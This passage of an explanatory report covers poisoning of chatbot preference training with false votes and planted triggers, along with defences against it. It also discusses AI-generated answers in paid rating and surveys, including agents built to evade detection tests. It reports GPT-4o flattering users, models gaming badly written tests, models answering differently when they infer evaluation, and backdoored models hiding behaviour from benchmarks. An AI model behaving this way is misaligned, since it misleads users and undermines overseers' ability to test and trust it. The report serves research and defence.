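Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the rate of mentions rose exponentially. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial impact. Their own formula for Llama 3 and Tesla suggests otherwise:

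| Share of pairs poisoned | Answers mentioning Tesla after the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |

Each extra percentage point multiplies the rate by about four, but the rate starts so low that the first point makes almost no practical difference. More vulnerable combinations of model and target would reach high rates after fewer points.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covered 65 papers and described RLHF as relatively robust because an attack had to poison at least 5% of the data. That figure comes from a single study by Rando and Tramèr, who thought poisoning that much might be impractical. The review also cites a 2024 study in which 1% was enough in some cases, so 5% is better read as what one attack required than as a safe limit for RLHF.

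### Whether the share or the number matters

In a training set of a million votes, 5% is 50,000 votes, while the 200 false votes in *LLM Hypnosis* would be 0.02%. Large developers are therefore much safer if an attack's success depends on the share of bad examples than if it depends on the number.

Theoretical work on preference training suggests that an attack's effect depends on the share of votes that are false. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses an attacker who reverses votes in a fixed dataset, using a simplified version of DPO in which the model scores each answer by adding up a fixed list of its features. Here, reversing a vote changes the push on the model by the same amount, however confident the model already is. If the model predicts an 80% chance that people prefer A, an honest vote for A pushes it towards A with a strength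 of 0.2, while a false vote for B pushes it towards B with a strength of 0.8, a total change of 1. If the model is 99% confident, the strengths are 0.01 and 0.99, which also total 1.

Each reversed vote has a limited effect, so the attacker needs enough of them to outweigh the honest votes. The honest votes' effect is summed over the whole dataset, so doubling them in the same proportions roughly doubles the minimum number of reversals. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed an attacker who adds new pairs. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of that result, the number of pairs needed also grows in proportion to the existing data. The attackers in both papers know the whole dataset, which no chatbot user does.

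Experiments on other kinds of training suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

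These documents were part of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and involved no votes. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a finished model on example answers and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but they did not test preference training. The closest test is in *LLM Hypnosis*. When 100 false votes about financial news were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. This test again used multiple-choice questions, the format in which planting false facts worked best.

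The theoretical papers and the experiments may both be right, because their clean data differ in how they relate to the attack. In the theoretical papers, the attacker tries to change the model's overall behaviour, and honest votes counteract that. In the experiments, the extra clean data had little to do with the attack. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, and preference data on other subjects doesn't reveal what the stock market did. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that clean feedback mostly pushes the model in unrelated directions, so it can't cancel the false votes.

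If that is correct, a developer's million votes protect it well on subjects that many users vote on. Someone who wanted to make ChatGPT ruder to everyone would have to outvote many people, but someone spreading a rumour about a small company might face no honest votes. PoisonBench can't settle the question because its dataset stayed the same size, so the share and the number rose together.

### How honest thumbs helped make GPT-4o flattering

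User votes apparently helped to make GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, worse without any attacker being involved. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

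A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. ChatGPT's training already combined several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs signal was therefore probably one cause among several.

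A change in weights can have this effect even if every user votes the same way as before. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6. The order switches at about 29%.

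In a poisoning attack, someone records a preference they don't have. The people who clicked on GPT-4o's answers presumably did like them, but a person can like an answer that is bad for them. Removing fake accounts wouldn't fix this, since the accounts were real, and collecting more votes would only measure the same preference more precisely.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. The results were good, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the trial users liked it. A developer that trains a model to win approval and then checks it by measuring approval is likely to miss this kind of fault.

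The case also confirms that at least one large developer gave ordinary users' votes enough weight to affect a released model, which laboratory experiments can't establish. It doesn't show that a few hundred dishonest votes would have been noticeable among those of 500 million users.

### Defences and what they cost

A developer can try to filter out dishonest feedback. Suppose 1,000 of a million votes are false, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest votes. It removes 900 false votes and 49,950 honest ones. Votes are plentiful, so the developer might accept that loss. But 100 false votes remain, and in *LLM Hypnosis* 100 were enough to produce a statistically significant effect.

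The honest votes a filter removes are also unlikely to be random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, notes that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A filter that looks for unusual votes may therefore discard votes from experts who know that the popular answer is wrong, or from people in a small community. A filter could instead discard votes on answers whose wording the user supplied. This would catch some attacks, but it would also remove honest feedback from people who wanted a translation or proofreading.

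Filters that check text for signs of a trigger have performed poorly. ONION, a widely used filter, looks for words that don't fit their sentence. Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all the attacks tested against it remained effective. Attackers got past it with triggers that read naturally.

Limiting how many votes each user can contribute is simpler. If the limit is five, an attacker who needs 200 false votes needs 40 accounts, which would cost $4 at 10 cents per phone code. Even if the attacker needed 5% of a million votes, or 50,000, the 10,000 accounts would cost only $1,000. A limit therefore protects a developer mainly by making the attacker run many accounts, which the developer may detect. The influence limiter, which gives accounts more weight as they prove accurate, would be harder to exploit, but it needs each answer to be reliably judged later.

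A developer could also train on a random 1% of its votes. An attacker would then have to submit 20,000 false votes to get 200 into training. This helps only if the attack's success depends on the number of false votes rather than their share of all votes, and the developer loses most of what honest users said about rare subjects.

A third approach changes how the developer combines people's preferences. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), raters who understand how a system combines their choices can have a reason to misreport them. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Kleine Buening and colleagues, proposes estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median.

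Suppose five raters want a model to give detail a weight of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims to want 100, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because it estimates preferences from a limited number of votes and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between giving raters an incentive to be honest and the quality of the final model. A median ignores how strongly people feel, even when a minority has a good reason to feel strongly. The method also needs enough votes from each person to infer what they want, which is more realistic for paid raters than for users who rarely rate responses. A strategyproof rule is also not necessarily sybilproof. If the rater who wants more detail adds six accounts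 that all report 100, the median becomes 100.

Changing the training rule seems to offer only modest protection. Fu and colleagues compared five rules on one model. Quality dropped by an average of 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, the most resistant alternative. A version of DPO designed to tolerate mistaken votes did little better than the original, with a drop of 29 points. This may be because random mistakes partly cancel out, while an attacker's false votes all push in the same direction.

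The last chance to catch a problem is just before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers and block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. These measures take time, and they sometimes mean holding back a popular update because a few people have a bad feeling about it.

Developers can test for flattery because they now know to look for it, but a planted behaviour is harder to find. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on data with 10% of pairs poisoned. The models became more likely to criticise AI unprompted when the subject came up, yet they still improved on a benchmark. In PoisonBench, one model gave normal answers when the year in the prompt was 2020 to 2023 and much less helpful ones from 2024 on, so a test using only the earlier years would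 have missed the problem. The poisoned data covered only 2024 and 2025, but the behaviour carried over to 2026 and 2027.

### What small models leave open

The experiments show that the training methods alone don't stop false votes from changing a model. The number of false votes needed to change a commercial chatbot is much less certain, partly because of model size. PoisonBench found no consistent effect of size up to 32 billion parameters, but the largest commercial models are probably far bigger.

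The larger unknown is how developers use the votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers collect and combine human judgements in very different ways and often give only some of their reasons, or none. Outsiders generally don't know what share of users' votes a company keeps, whether it trains on them directly, or how much weight it gives them relative to signals that need no human rater. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test safeguards that commercial systems may have.

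Later training could also weaken or remove an attack. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. In the studies that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, clean data removed some attacks completely but left others working. A company that updates its chatbot every few months might accidentally erase a false fact, or reinforce it if the attacker keeps voting.

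A developer could measure its exposure to dishonest feedback by adding false votes about harmless invented facts to a copy of its feedback data. It would then run its usual filters and training, and count how many false votes it takes before the model states those facts in ordinary conversation. Repeating the test with datasets of different sizes would show whether the share of false votes or their number matters in its system.

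## Studies of AI answers submitted by paid raters and survey respondents

A developer that distrusts anonymous votes can pay people to compare answers. But even a rater who has passed a proof-of-personhood check can paste the question into a chatbot and submit whichever answer it picks. The rater does this to finish sooner, not to change the model as in deliberate preference poisoning.

AI developers publish little about their raters, so most of the evidence comes from online surveys and other crowd work. The people who rate AI answers sometimes do this other work too. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls working full-time on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where tasks ranged from surveys to AI training.

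### Crowd workers and ChatGPT in 2023

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers around June 1, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release.

Ready-made detectors worked badly on these texts, so the researchers trained their own on the original abstracts, 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. The detector was 99% accurate on test summaries. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the margins of error are wide, at 31–61% for the higher estimate and 20–45% for the lower.

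Keystroke records gave some support. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector labelled all five human. This is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in 20. The pasted summaries are more informative. Thirteen of them shared little text with the original abstract, so the workers had probably pasted from somewhere else, and the detector flagged ten of these.

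The task was also nearly ideal for a chatbot because it was tedious for a person and easy to copy into a prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues were unsure how far the result would apply to other tasks.

### Newer estimates

Later studies produced very different rates, partly because they counted different things:

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (2026), *A Penny for Your Prompts* | People who seemed to use AI for at least one written answer | 8% | 84% |
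| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | People who failed any of five tests for AI | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Surveys that software completed by itself | 1% or less | 11–16% |

Prolific is a platform that recruits people for research and checks their identity. It did far better than MTurk in all three studies.

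Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people per platform. They identified AI use mainly from signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm who had used it. Their count includes people who only wanted help with grammar. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, the number they flagged fell from four to none, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

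To estimate false positives, Zhang and colleagues gave their survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. If the tests catch every AI agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the true share of agents would be about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. The failure rate on Prolific is close enough to the in-person rate that the difference could be chance. The tests may also miss people who only use AI for help and flag people who paste text for other reasons.

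Prolific paid for the third study and supplied its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. However, only five AI agents produced the 125 surveys, and outsiders can't test the detector. Most of the responses it flagged on MTurk were too poor to resemble a modern AI agent's work and seemed to come from the simple scripted bots that have troubled surveys for decades.

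Other widely quoted figures are even less precise measures of AI use. Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, but that doesn't mean a third do so in any given survey. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste something, but some may have had innocent reasons.

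The highest rates all come from MTurk. Amazon announced that it would shut the platform down on September 30, 2026 (TechSpot, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years*, 2026). MTurk's workers and bot operators may move to other platforms.

### An automated survey respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether software could complete a whole survey undetected. He built a respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it a new age, income, education and political affiliation for each run.

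Surveys often include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, meant to catch people who aren't reading. The program took 20 of these checks 300 times each and failed ten of the 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Each survey cost about five cents to complete, and a typical survey might pay $1.50.

Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would change which candidate led. For example, a one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 responses, so 17 false ones reverse it. But a one-point lead in a poll of that size is well within the margin of error, so the poll had not established who was ahead. Westwood estimated that 55 to 97 false responses would produce a lead outside the margin of error.

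To save time, the program produced most of its answers without going through a survey page, and it never joined a real survey panel. An attacker would have to open accounts on a panel and wait for invitations. Suppose a panel has 100,000 honest members and invites 1,600 people at random. To get an average of 17 fakes into the poll, the attacker would need about 1,070 accounts, all of which would have to avoid suspicion until the invitations went out.

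### Replies and later tests

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a set of checks is much easier than staying on a panel that tracks each account's devices and past answers. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, although he writes in his draft that he released the code for generating answers and kept back only the scripts that submit them.

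Survey companies have mostly responded by describing their own checks. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) cites verified phone numbers, public records and consistent answers over time. 8.6% of Verasight's respondents failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, a higher share than on Prolific but far lower than on MTurk. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now but accepts that the capability is real.

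Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could get past their tests. Six of the designers had not seen the tests, which caught all six of their agents. A seventh designer, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the tests never caught. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 fee.

That loss would deter someone who wants the fee, but not someone who wants to change the result. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost $324, plus the cost of the accounts. The price will probably fall as AI agents get cheaper and more capable.

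Surveys that anyone can join are much more exposed to AI answers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-care survey, advertised on social media and elsewhere, that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

*Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges that there was insufficient evidence for an earlier suggestion, by the same researchers, that bots had entered one of their datasets from Prolific. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English, and that people were buying and selling MTurk worker accounts on Facebook.

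### From surveys to AI training

None of these studies measured people comparing two AI answers. A comparison may need only a click, so a rater saves less work by using a chatbot than someone who has to write a paragraph. But a chatbot saves a lot of work if the answers are long or about a difficult subject such as organic chemistry. A click also leaves no text or typing pattern to check, which makes AI use harder to detect.

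Many AI raters also work under different conditions from survey respondents. A contractor with a steady job and a supervisor has more to lose than someone answering a $1 survey. The survey rates therefore show that paid people submit chatbot answers when it is easy and nobody stops them, but we can't use them to estimate what share of any company's preference data comes from chatbots.

### When raters share a model

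Developers often ask several people to judge the same pair of answers, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks it 84% of the time.

Suppose three of the five raters ask the same model, which also picks the better answer 70% of the time and gives all three the same reply. Those three always form a majority, so the other two can never change the result.

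| | Five independent raters | Three of the five use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority picks the better answer | 84% | 70% |
| All five agree | 17% | 37% |
| A unanimous choice is right | 99% | 93% |

The raters in the second group agree more than twice as often, but their majority verdict is worse. A developer that measured quality by agreement would prefer this group. If it dropped the raters who agreed least with the others, it would drop the two who do their own work. Each of those two matches any other rater 58% of the time, while the three who use the model match the others 79% of the time on average. Paying raters to agree would also reward the three who use the model.

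If the developer knew which raters had used the model, it could count their answers as one, and the majority would be right 78% of the time. A better model can also improve the result. If the model were right 90% of the time, the majority would be too, which is more often than with five independent people. But the developer would be paying three people for one model's answers, without knowing which model it was.

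Accuracy doesn't help on questions of taste. Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer and the model prefers a long one. A majority of five independent raters would choose the long answer only 16% of the time, but if three of the five submitted the model's choice, the majority would choose it every time. Training on those votes would make the chatbot wordier than most of its users want.

Survey research suggests that AI answers share such leanings. In Westwood's tests, 86% of the invented respondents named China as America's main military rival, despite their different backgrounds, though he had no human sample to compare them with. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI respondents made some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Telling a model to imitate different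 people therefore does not restore the variety of a real sample.

Answers from different models may not be independent either. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all leaned towards socially desirable answers when they inferred they were being evaluated.

AI answers that share a leaning shift results in one direction, as an attacker's false votes do. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether people are more willing to support an American military strike if the target is not a democracy. The difference in support was about 9 percentage points among people and 34 among his AI respondents, which usually identified what the study was about. Adding those responses to a human sample would make the effect look larger than it is.

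### AI judges and tasks that software can check

Developers also use AI judgements on purpose. Since 2022, for example, Anthropic has trained models partly on an AI's choice of which answer better follows a set of written principles. Unlike when a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the developer chooses the model, writes its instructions, can test it for bias and knows that its judgements are not independent of one another. Using a model directly is also likely to be cheaper than paying a worker to ask one, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out.

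For some tasks, software can check an answer without a judge, by running a program against its tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Dishonest raters can't change the result, but a model may learn to pass a badly written test without doing what the test's author wanted.

These substitutes reduce developers' dependence on anonymous raters, but they can't replace every human judgment. A test can show that code runs but not that a beginner will understand an explanation of it. An AI judge can apply a rule about politeness, but people have to decide what the rule should be and whether the results seem polite to them. Some questions depend on experience that a model doesn't have. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, note that an AI agent can fluently answer a survey about shampoo but has never used any.

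Developers also need people to check the AI judge, and hidden AI use can make that check unreliable. Suppose a judge agrees with real people on 75% of comparisons. A developer tests it against paid raters who, unknown to the developer, take 40% of their choices from the same model that serves as the judge. The judge matches all of those choices and 75% of the rest, so it appears to agree with people 85% of the time. A small group of supervised raters would give a more accurate estimate than a large anonymous one, and with 500 comparisons they could measure the judge's true agreement rate to within about four percentage points.
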